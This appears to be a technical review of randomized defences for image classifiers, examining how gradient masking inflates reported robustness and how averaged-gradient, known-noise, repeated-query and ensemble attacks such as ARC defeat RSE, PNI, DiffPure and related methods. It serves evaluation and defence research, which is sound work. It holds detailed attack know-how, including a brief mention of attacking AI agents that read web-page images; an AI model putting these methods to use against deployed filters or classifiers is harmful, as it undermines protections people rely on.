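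This network also shows that training against averaged gradients does not prevent masking. At 0.07, its accuracy was 31.2% under the one-draw attack and 13.4% under the averaged one, a larger gap than for the original Adv-BNN. The 31.2% could be a copying error, since the same number appears in the neighbouring column and accuracy fell by only seven points when the limit doubled.

Because of problems in the published code, Zimmermann did not retest the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet models. The 14-point claim therefore still rests on a one-draw attack, and the STL-10 results make the claim doubtful.

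Adv-BNN had shown no sign of trouble under transfer attacks. Liu, Li and colleagues measured how well adversarial images made on model $A$ work on model $B$ with

$$\rho_{A \to B} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}[B] - \mathrm{Acc}[B \mid A]}{\mathrm{Acc}[B] - \mathrm{Acc}[B \mid B]},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}[B \mid A]$ is the accuracy of $B$ on images made to fool $A$. A value above 1 would mean that borrowed images beat a direct attack, which is a warning sign of masking. Between RSE, Adv-BNN and the adversarially trained network, $\rho$ was only about 0.5 to 0.6. The one-draw attack on Adv-BNN was thus stronger than the transfer attacks, but on STL-10 it was still much weaker than the averaged one.

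### PNI against the same network without noise

PNI learns the strength of its noise. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that PNI raised accuracy under PGD by 6.8 points over adversarial training alone.

Popovic and colleagues retested it on a larger network, ResNet-50, with 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They adversarially trained the network with and without PNI, so a direct comparison shows the effect of the noise. Their attack used ten PGD steps and five restarts, with either one draw or an average of 25 draws per step. The results at a limit of 4/255 were:

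| Network | No attack | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| Noise on weights, one coefficient per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise on weights, one per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Noise on weights, one per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noise on layer outputs, one per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Noise on layer outputs, one per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

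All five versions of PNI beat the noise-free network by 4 to 12 points under one-draw PGD but fell below it by 3 to 8 points under EOT. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the noise-free network scored 65.44%, while the PNI networks scored 66.64% to 70.26% with one draw and 59.04% to 62.70% with 25 draws.

Popovic and colleagues conclude that PNI harms robustness and that its apparent gain comes mainly from masking. But at 4/255, every PNI network was more accurate than the noise-free network on unmodified images, and each extra point of clean accuracy went with a loss of nearly two points under EOT. The noise-free network roughly fits the same trend. PNI may therefore have shifted the balance between clean and robust accuracy without worsening the tradeoff between them.

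This could happen because the noise weakens the attack used in training, so the network learns from weaker adversarial images and becomes more accurate on clean images but less robust. Training a noise-free network against a somewhat weaker attack would test this explanation. The explanation fits the results at 2/255 less well, where adding weight noise with one coefficient per layer raised clean accuracy by only 0.26 points and lowered accuracy under EOT by 2.74 points.

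The comparison also uses unequal attack budgets, since the EOT attack computed 1,250 gradients per image and the attack on the noise-free network computed only 50. A fair test would use more steps against the noise-free network too, which might lower its accuracy a little. Popovic and colleagues do not explain how they scored the restarts. If they counted an attack as successful when any of five single noisy passes was wrong, they would have penalised PNI for chance mistakes.

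They repeated the experiment with DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They added noise to only one layer of each block and fine-tuned a trained network instead of training from scratch. At 4/255, the noise-free network scored 27.24%. PNI with one coefficient per layer scored 31.07% under one-draw PGD and 25.90% with five draws. EOT reduced accuracy less than it did for ResNet-50, perhaps because the network had less noise or the attack averaged fewer draws.

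Averaging the gradient over several noise draws does not make up for a weak attack. With one noise coefficient per layer, DeiT-S scored 41.56% under FGSM with five draws, compared with 39.98% for the network without noise. A tester who used only this one-step attack would still have concluded that PNI helped.

Popovic and colleagues' result also weakens the case for later defences such as Learn2Perturb and weight-covariance alignment. They list both among the defences whose designers relied on the five warning signs to rule out masking. PNI passes the same checks, so passing them is not good evidence that either defence works.

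In a passage discussing PNI and Learn2Perturb, Dhar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attacks averaging over the noise have often defeated randomized defences that lack proofs of robustness. But they support this by citing *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which came out before PNI, and Tramèr and colleagues' general study of adaptive attacks. Popovic and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence about PNI.

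### Fixed noise combined with adversarial training

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared fixed and learned noise in the same setting. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with RSE, with adversarial training, with both together, and with PNI, which already includes adversarial training. They attacked the networks with C&W for 200 iterations and PGD for up to 1,000, adapting both attacks to the noise.

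Adversarial training did better than RSE under PGD, the attack it had trained on, but worse under C&W. Liu and colleagues had found PGD-based adversarial training slightly ahead even under C&W, but on a different network. Dziedzic and Krishnan plotted accuracy against distortion as well as against $c$, which matters because the same $c$ can produce different distortions. At $c = 0.4$, C&W moved images by 0.63 on RSE and 0.57 on the adversarially trained network.

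RSE with adversarial training did better than adversarial training alone under both attacks, and better than PNI in most cases. Under C&W, PNI did about as well as adversarial training at most distortion levels and slightly better at high ones. This agrees with Popovic and colleagues' conclusion that PNI adds little once the attack accounts for the noise.

Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute RSE's advantage to a network's activations tolerating more noise than its weights before accuracy collapses. The activations can take more noise because their standard deviations are about ten times larger than those of the weights, and there are about ten times as many of them.

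More noise also makes single gradients less reliable, so an attack needs more draws to estimate the average direction. The paper does not state how many draws the attacks in this comparison averaged. If the number was the same for RSE and PNI, the attack would have been less effective against the noisier network. The results favour RSE with adversarial training, but they do not show how much of its lead would remain under an attack with enough draws.

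### When averaging is not enough

A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", shows that a randomized network can also mask its gradients in ways that EOT does not fix. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed it to run in a single pass without adversarial training. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds fresh Gaussian noise and other random changes, and stacks them into one input for the network. It then combines class scores from several layers using a rule called CrossMax, which normalises the scores and returns the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

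The original paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images per dataset at a limit of 8/255. They added one improvement at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
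| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' scores, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with a different loss and up to 100 draws | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and a tuned version of AutoAttack's PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average had a larger effect on CIFAR-10 than first adding EOT, 21.4 points compared with 5.1. Most of the masking that these two steps removed therefore seems to come from how the defence combines scores. The order of the steps affects this comparison, because 500 PGD steps had already averaged out some of the noise before EOT was added. The later gain also combines more draws with a new loss, so the table does not isolate the share due to averaging. In a separate test on 32 images, accuracy fell as the number of draws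 rose, but using more than 100 did not consistently strengthen the attack.

At 11% accuracy on 100 images, the standard error from the choice of images is about three percentage points, which is small compared with the fall from 62% to 11%. However, the test is only weak evidence about RSE, which has no CrossMax and is trained differently.

Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their own attack. An earlier version ran in several stages and measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach $k \times 8/255$ after $k$ stages. They now recommend saving the finished images and scoring them with a separate program, which can also check the limit.

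### A theorem that predicts vanishing gradients

Zimmermann found that averaging made his attack on a Bayesian network stronger. In theory, averaging can have the opposite effect. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that in an idealised limit, the loss gradients of a Bayesian network average to exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

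for almost every input $x$ that the data distribution can produce. An attacker with unlimited draws would then have no direction to follow.

The argument treats the possible images as a smooth surface $M$ with fewer dimensions than there are pixels. It has three steps:

1. A large enough network with unlimited training data reaches zero loss everywhere on $M$. Its loss does not change along the surface, so any remaining gradient points straight off it.
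2. For any network whose gradient off the surface is $v$, there is another network that gives the same outputs on $M$ but has gradient $-v$.
3. Both networks fit the data equally well. If the prior does not favour either, the posterior gives them equal weight and their gradients cancel.

The third step requires the whole posterior to balance; it is not enough for each network to have an opposite partner. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove it under narrower conditions.

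Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. For such a process, the average prediction after training has the form

$$\bar z(x) = \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ are the training images, $a_i$ are numbers that do not depend on $x$, and $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs. Suppose $K(x, x_i) = g(x^\top x_i)$ and $M$ is a linear subspace, the equivalent of a flat plane through the origin. If $v$ is a direction perpendicular to $M$, the slope of the average prediction along $v$ is

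$$\sum_i a_i\, g'(x^\top x_i)\; v^\top x_i = 0,$$

because every training image lies in $M$ and so $v^\top x_i = 0$.

In this special case, the protection is more than gradient masking. Moving the image any distance along $v$ leaves every $x^\top x_i$ unchanged, so the average prediction stays the same. But for typical networks, $K$ also depends on the length of $x$, which grows as the image leaves the subspace. The slope is therefore zero on $M$ but can become non-zero once the image moves off it. PGD usually starts from a random nearby point, so it would rarely start exactly where the gradient is zero.

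The result requires an infinitely wide network, the exact posterior and data on a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that the cancellation should hold approximately on curved surfaces too, since nearby training images often have the most influence on a prediction. They also note that the average gradient vanishes but the gradients of individual weight draws generally do not. A network that predicts from one draw would therefore not get the same protection.

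Neither RSE nor Adv-BNN meets these conditions. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that averaging over an arbitrary distribution of weights will not produce the cancellation, so the theorem does not support RSE's hand-set noise. Adv-BNN uses independent Gaussians instead of the exact posterior, and it trains on adversarial images.

Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images. They trained fully connected networks with variational inference and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slower but samples the posterior more accurately. Clean accuracy was about 95% on MNIST and 89% to 92% on Fashion-MNIST. As they averaged more draws, every component of the gradient shrank towards zero, and FGSM and PGD had little success.

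If the average gradient shrinks as more draws are included, that is only weak evidence of cancellation, because averaging reduces random differences between draws even when the true average is not zero. Suppose single-draw gradients have a typical length of 1 and their true average has a length of 0.1. Averaging 100 draws then gives a length of about 0.14, and averaging 1,000 gives about 0.105. A plot of these lengths would show a steep fall, but the average of 100 draws would already have a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so the shorter length would not weaken the attack.

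Gradient-free attacks are more informative here. Bortolussi and colleagues report that their Bayesian networks also resisted these attacks substantially better than ordinary networks. Masked gradients cannot explain that result, though it comes from tests on small greyscale images and fairly simple networks.

Results on colour photographs suggest the opposite. Liu, Li and colleagues found that a Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended one, and Zimmermann found that averaged gradients were more useful to the attacker than single ones. Neither finding contradicts the theorem, because these networks do not satisfy its assumptions. But a designer who trains a convolutional network with variational inference should not expect the gradients to cancel.

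### Separating the three effects

Adversarial training, noise, and learning the strength of that noise often change together in these experiments. Some comparisons change fewer things at once:

| Comparison | What differs | Draws per attack step | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network and undefended network (Liu, Li and colleagues) | Learned random weights | 1 | None |
| Adv-BNN and Bayesian network (Liu, Li and colleagues) | Adversarial training | 1 | Large gain |
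| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks and tuned network (Zimmermann) | Learned random weights, stronger training attack | Several, number not given | +0.6 points at 0.035, +2.6 at 0.07 |
| PNI and the same network without noise (Popovic and colleagues) | Learned noise | 25 | −2.9 to −8.3 points at 4/255 |
| RSE with and without adversarial training (Dziedzic and Krishnan) | Adversarial training, plus weaker pixel noise on CIFAR-10 | Not given | Gain |
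| Adversarial training with and without RSE (Dziedzic and Krishnan) | Fixed noise | Not given | Gain |

Adversarial training has the clearest effect. Bayesian weights had no measurable effect without it, and adversarial training also made RSE more robust. The claimed 14-point gain over RSE therefore includes the benefit of adversarial training.

The effect of noise on an adversarially trained network is less certain. Popovic and colleagues found that noise reduced robustness, and theirs is the cleanest comparison because they changed only the noise and stated the number of draws. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that RSE's fixed noise improved robustness, but did not state how many draws their attacks averaged over. The difference could come from the type and strength of the noise, or from how well each attack averaged it out.

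None of these comparisons isolates the effect of learning the noise. RSE and PNI differ in whether training sets the noise strength, but also in where the noise is added and how strong it is. Learn2Perturb and CTRW come closest to isolating it, and most of the gain under PGD remained when the classification loss did not set the noise or when the noise's spread was fixed. But CTRW's attack used single draws, so a good deal of its gain may come from masking. A better experiment would train a network with learned noise, copy the final noise strengths into a second network, shuffle them between layers while keeping the overall amount of noise similar, and train the second network with them fixed. Attacking both networks with enough draws could then show whether the learned distribution of noise across layers is useful.

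Whether Adv-BNN beats RSE also remains open. Liu, Li and colleagues attacked both, but with only one random draw per attack step. Zimmermann averaged gradients across draws but tested only Adv-BNN, while Dziedzic and Krishnan averaged them for RSE and PNI but did not test Adv-BNN. A direct test would require adversarially training both networks and attacking each with enough draws that adding more no longer lowers its accuracy.

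## Testing whether the randomness itself adds robustness

Training with noise changes a network's weights, and those weights may resist attacks even with the noise switched off. A test of the randomness itself therefore has to measure what the network gains from drawing fresh noise for every prediction. Several groups have tried this, most often on DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model.

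### Training a network to ignore the noise

Retraining protects clean accuracy in defences that change the image at random, but Gao and colleagues point out that it also weakens the defence. If the network learns to give the same answer whichever random change is applied, which they call invariance, it answers as it would without the defence, so the randomness cannot protect it.

They illustrate this with a one-dimensional model. Each input is a single number $x$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The undefended classifier classifies by the sign of $x$. The defence adds normal noise with mean 1, which shifts every input to the right and blurs it. Retraining moves the classifier's cut-off from 0 to 1, which cancels the shift but not the blur. A majority vote over many draws then removes the blur and restores the undefended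 classifier.

Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the attacker can move $x$ by 0.5. The noisy input has variance 2, so the retrained classifier is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.760$ without an attack and $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2}) = 0.638$ with one. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack, which here is $0.638/0.760 = 0.839$.

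| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct inputs that stay correct, same draw | Correct inputs that stay correct, new draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Noise, no retraining | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 | 0.753 |
| Noise, retrained | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 | 0.722 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

The noise raises the reported robustness ratio from 0.822 to 0.857, and retraining and voting remove the gain. But over all inputs, the noise lowers accuracy both with and without an attack. The ratio rises only because it excludes the many inputs that the noise makes the classifier get wrong before the attack.

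The gain also depends on using the same noise draw before and after the attack, as their formula does. With a new draw for the attacked input, the ratio falls to 0.753 without retraining and 0.722 with it, both below the undefended classifier's 0.822. The noise therefore does not make this classifier more robust in any useful sense.

Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting robustness, as they define it, strictly falls as invariance rises. The result does not rule out a benefit from training with noise, because training here can only move a cut-off along a line, while training a real network can also change which features it relies on. A network that gave the same answer after every input change of up to 8/255 would be invariant to noise of that size, and no attack within that limit could fool it. It would gain nothing from fresh noise because its weights would already protect it.

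Gao and colleagues tested the trade-off on ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They attacked a 34-layer network with 96.9% clean accuracy at a limit of 8/255. One defence was BaRT with up to six random transformations. Fine-tuning on transformed images brought clean accuracy above 90% but raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

The other defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. Before fine-tuning, targeted attacks almost never worked when the standard deviation was 0.3 or more. After fine-tuning, they worked much more often. Some of the earlier resistance was probably of little use, because noise that hides the object from the network also hides the attacker's change. Gao and colleagues describe BaRT as nearly ineffective after fine-tuning, but describe Gaussian noise only as less effective. They did not report attacks on the fine-tuned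 networks with the randomness switched off, which would have shown how much of the remaining protection came from the weights.

### Fixing the random seed

To isolate the effect of randomness, Lucas and colleagues reset the random number generator to the same seed before each prediction, so that the network added identical noise every time. They ran PGD against both this version and the randomized one on CIFAR-10.

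Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, became equally robust with and without fresh noise at about five copies. This is expected, since voting over several copies removes most of the randomness. An energy-based defence, which adds noise to an image and then moves it towards images that a trained model scores as typical, was almost equally robust with and without fresh noise.

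DiffPure's score did change, from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed seed. It scored 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and with three it did as well as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of its robustness comes from the denoising, not the randomness.

The attack was probably too weak to support that conclusion. An accuracy of 88% is close to what DiffPure achieves on unmodified images, so the attack barely lowered the random version's accuracy. Three seeds also leave an attacker with very little uncertainty, because averaging three gradients covers every case exactly. An attack that does no better against three seeds than against unlimited fresh noise may not work when gradients change between steps.

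Even with a perfect attack, a fixed-seed test answers a different question from a test with fresh noise. Let $c(\delta, r)$ be 1 if the network is right after the change $\delta$ under draw $r$, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_\delta c(\delta, r)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\delta \mathbb{E}_r\big[c(\delta, r)\big].$$

The left side is the accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise before choosing $\delta$. The right side is the accuracy on one draw against an attacker who must choose $\delta$ before the noise is drawn. Suppose there are two equally likely draws, each with an adversarial change that fails on the other. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while an attacker who doesn't know it succeeds half the time, however much computation they use. This 50-point gap involves no gradient masking, and it is real protection as long as the noise stays secret and the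 attacker has only one try.

### DiffPure under stronger attacks

Computing the exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early attacks on DiffPure used substitutes. Nie and colleagues' original test put its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 70.64%. *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered this to 46.88% with a stronger attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reviewed the existing tests and recommended a more reliable procedure. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack that computes the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all, and averages over many draws.

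Two later studies also gave the attacker the noise values that the defence would use. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the deterministic white-box setting. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) uses the same noise for the attack and the test. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a cap on the change to each pixel value. The studies used different classifiers and diffusion models, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

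| Study | Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with a memory-saving gradient method | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* | Its own attack | 46.88% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | PGD with EOT and full gradients | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with EOT and full gradients | 45.83% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, one draw | 69.04% |
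| Liu, Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, ten draws | 55.96% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD, one draw | 71.9% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD, noise known | 23.7% |

DiffPure's measured robustness was 48 points lower when the attacker knew the noise than under one-draw PGD, a much larger drop than the 21 points that Lucas and colleagues found. Liu and Wei give an even lower figure, 16.8%, for the known-noise test by Liu, Liu and colleagues. Most of DiffPure's measured robustness therefore disappears when the attacker knows the noise, which contradicts Lucas and colleagues' conclusion.

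Liu, Liu and colleagues also separated the noise DiffPure adds at the start from the noise it adds while denoising. They compared a version that draws new noise at every denoising step with one that denoises deterministically. When the attacker knew only the initial noise, the deterministic version lost almost all its robustness, while the random version kept much of it. The random version lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew all the noise.

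Whether denoising is random or deterministic matters much less against an attacker who knows none of the noise. With 100 steps, *ADBM* found 45.83% robust accuracy for random denoising and 41.21% for deterministic denoising. With ten steps, it found 41.02% for both. Random denoising also lowered clean accuracy, by three percentage points with 100 steps and by seven with ten.

Liu and Wei call the accuracy with known noise genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. Liu, Liu and colleagues interpret a similar gap differently, arguing that even an accurate average gradient may not point in the best direction for the noise that the defence draws. The inequality above supports this point, because an attacker who must choose before the draw may not be able to do as well as one who knows it.

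Liu and Wei measured an average cosine of 0.082 between the adversarial changes that PGD found under two different seeds, which lets us estimate how much averaging could help. When many directions have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, no single direction can have an average cosine above $\sqrt{c}$ with them, so the limit here is $\sqrt{0.082} \approx 0.29$. PGD with EOT reached 0.17. Averaging more draws would probably help, but it could not come close to the cosine of 1 that corresponds to knowing the noise.

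Part of what they call masking may therefore be real protection against a single attempt. The cosine similarities do not prove this, because each seed may have many adversarial changes, including some that work for other seeds but that PGD did not find. If PGD is close to optimal when it knows the noise, DiffPure's true accuracy on one new draw of the noise is between 23.7% and 59.3% in their setup.

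The protection that remains with known noise comes from the diffusion model shrinking small differences between images. With the noise fixed, a cloud of slightly changed images shrank from a Euclidean radius of 1.00 to 0.24. More noise strengthened this effect, and robust accuracy with known noise rose from 0.1% at 10 diffusion steps to 35.3% at 150. However, the denoiser does not restore the original image, and in one test it moved adversarial images farther from the clean ones, from a distance of 1.08 to 3.64.

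On ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, Liu and Wei found 63.7% accuracy with fresh noise, 59.0% with EOT and 29.5% with known noise. These figures are probably too high because the attack used BPDA, which replaced the purifier's gradient with an approximation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, works badly here because diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images.

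Other recent tests also report low accuracy, though their results are harder to compare. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% on 64 images after 100 PGD iterations, for a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps. The paper notes that random outputs cause some mistakes by themselves. If a single mistake in the 100 iterations counts as a failure, this would lower the reported accuracy a great deal.

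Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) report in *TARO* that the DiffBreak attack can defeat standard diffusion purification with smooth, low-frequency changes. DiffBreak uses a perceptual measure of similarity, so its results do not measure robust accuracy at 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas propose repeatedly adjusting the image at test time instead of denoising it once. They warn that attacks on such methods must differentiate through the whole adjustment process, because omitting part of it greatly inflates the measured robustness.

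Another way to isolate the effect of randomness is to compare a noisy defence with a deterministic one. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. An attack built with knowledge of the defence lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1% with Gaussian noise and from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression, which involves no randomness. The attack averaged only two noise draws per step, and the test scored the noisy defence on fresh draws. With 60 pages, the confidence intervals overlap heavily (5% to 20% for noise and 2% to 17% for JPEG), so any advantage from randomness was too small to measure.

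### Submitting the same image again

Fresh noise gives an attacker a new chance with every attempt. If the network is right 95% of the time on an attacked image, the probability that it is right on all 20 attempts is $0.95^{20} = 0.36$.

Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter could upload it from many accounts, and a group could share the work. The threat is less realistic if a few failures lock the account or alert a person.

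Averaging or voting helps on images that most passes get right. The table assumes that all wrong passes choose the same class.

| One pass is right | Prediction rule | Right once | Right 20 times in a row | Right 1,000 times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | One pass | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 95% | Vote of 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 31% |
| 95% | Vote of 11 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 99.4% |
| 55% | Vote of 11 | 63% | 0.01% | 0% |
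| 55% | Vote of 101 | 84% | 3% | 0% |

On the 55% image, an attacker who keeps trying has a good chance of success even against a vote of 101 passes. An adaptive attack tends to create such images because it lowers the probability of a correct answer as far as it can. To measure this effect, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the number of attempts grew, randomized smoothing became less robust than its fixed-seed version, even with votes of 100.

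A fixed seed prevents this attack because the same image always gets the same answer. Averaged over many images, the fixed version is right as often as the random version is on a single attempt, and repeated attempts do not lower its accuracy. It can do worse on an individual image. If 5% of noise draws misclassify an image, there is a 5% chance that the designer has fixed one of those draws, which makes the mistake permanent. A random classifier is at least as vulnerable as a fixed one only on average, although Lucas and colleagues state that this holds for every image.

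Fixing the seed also lets an attacker who learns it attack the exact noise in use, as in the tests of DiffPure with known noise. It also invalidates the proofs behind randomized smoothing. A designer might instead compute each image's seed from the image and a secret key. Changing one pixel by a single step would then produce new noise, so the attacker could again make repeated attempts with almost identical images.

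### Choosing between classifiers at random

The strongest case for fresh randomness comes from game theory. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example with two classifiers and an input that an attacker can change to fool either one, but not both with the same change. If the defender picks a classifier at random after the attacker has chosen a change, the attack fails half the time. The paper also proves that when both sides may randomize, the game always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

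Let $h_1$ be any deterministic classifier for a two-class problem, and let $h_2$ be the best classifier against the best attack on $h_1$. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* proves that a random mixture that uses $h_1$ with a suitable probability $\alpha$, and $h_2$ otherwise, has lower worst-case risk than $h_1$ alone.

The attacker in this theorem does not randomize, and incurs a penalty $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for every input they change. A second version penalizes the distance moved. The probability $\alpha$ must exceed both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, a change that fools only $h_2$ succeeds 5% of the time, which is too rare to justify the penalty of 0.1. A change that fools only $h_1$ is still worthwhile, but its net value is 0.85, down from 0.9 against $h_1$ alone. The mixture therefore gains where $h_2$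 is right, without giving the attacker a reason to target $h_2$.

Standard tests of robust accuracy do not penalise the attacker, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\alpha$ has to approach 1, so the mixture in the theorem becomes almost identical to $h_1$ and the guaranteed advantage vanishes. The two-classifier example shows that an advantage is possible without a penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

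The paper nevertheless reported a large gain from choosing randomly between two networks. The defence used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and otherwise a second network trained on adversarial images made for the first. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. With only two networks, the attack could compute the expected loss exactly, so it had no sampling error.

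Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), showed that the attack was faulty anyway because it maximised the classifiers' average loss, which can favour a change that fools none of them. For example, two linear classifiers might have decision boundaries that meet at right angles, each 0.9 from the input, while the attacker can move the input by 1. Moving straight towards either boundary fools that classifier. Moving diagonally covers only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither. If each classifier's score equals the distance to its boundary, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.60 after the diagonal move and 0.54 after a straight one, so an attack that maximises average loss chooses the diagonal move.

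Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each, it estimates the shortest path across the decision boundary and moves the perturbed input just far enough in that direction to cross it. It keeps the move only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for pairs of networks trained with the method from *Randomization matters*.

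| Network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, PGD on the average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

All five pairs looked more robust than a single network under PGD but less robust under ARC. The comparison uses different attacks for the pair and the single network, but robustness under ARC was also highest when the defence always used the first network. Restarting PGD from ten random points raised the ResNet-20 pair's apparent accuracy to 62.95%, because choosing the restart with the highest average loss favours input changes that fool neither network.

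A later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), proves that a random ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. It can be less robust than its best member, as these pairs were. Averaging the members' outputs gives no such guarantee, and the paper gives an example where the average is less robust than every member.

Random choice helps most when no single change to an image fools several members of the ensemble, which is hard to verify. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on adversarial images made for the others, so it seemed that an attacker could fool only one at a time, leaving accuracy near two thirds. The ARC attack reduced it to 14.88%. Some changes therefore fooled more than one network, even though changes made for one rarely fooled another. The same could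 be true of DiffPure's seeds, where changes made for one seed left 77.4% accuracy under another.

Gao and colleagues suggest using randomness to choose between independent ways of solving a task, such as using different kinds of input, so that an attack that defeats one does not defeat the rest. Gaussian noise in a single network does not obviously provide such a choice, since every draw of noise uses the same weights.

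RSE also loses most of any benefit from secret randomness when it averages many noise draws, because its answer then hardly depends on which draws it used. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a related result. A designer can turn a random classifier into a deterministic one that keeps its performance by drawing the noise values in advance, fixing them and taking a majority vote.

A rough calculation shows when a vote over fixed draws works even if the attacker knows their values. Suppose one draw is right at least 90% of the time after every permitted change to a small colour image. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote over $t$ draws is wrong on any given changed image with probability at most $e^{-0.32t}$. At a limit of 8/255, there are at most $17^{3072}$ changed images, so with more than about 27,200 draws, some fixed set gets all of them right. The number needed in practice may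 be far smaller. But if an attacker can push the chance of a correct draw below one half, a vote over many draws will usually be wrong, and only an unpredictable single draw retains any chance of a correct answer.

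## Fixed noise against attackers who can only query the model

Many classifiers run on a company's servers, where an attacker can submit images and see the outputs but cannot compute a gradient. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by comparing the outputs for slightly different images. Noise that would hardly slow a white-box attack can ruin these comparisons.

### Estimating a slope from two answers

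A score-based attack reads the score of every class. Let $f(x)$ be the correct class's lead over its closest rival, which the attacker wants to push below zero. A finite-difference attack picks a random direction $u$, takes a small step $\mu$ along it, and computes

$$\frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u.$$

The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack approximates the gradient by averaging over many directions. Random-search attacks keep any change that lowers $f$, without estimating the gradient. For example, Square Attack tries changes to randomly placed square patches.

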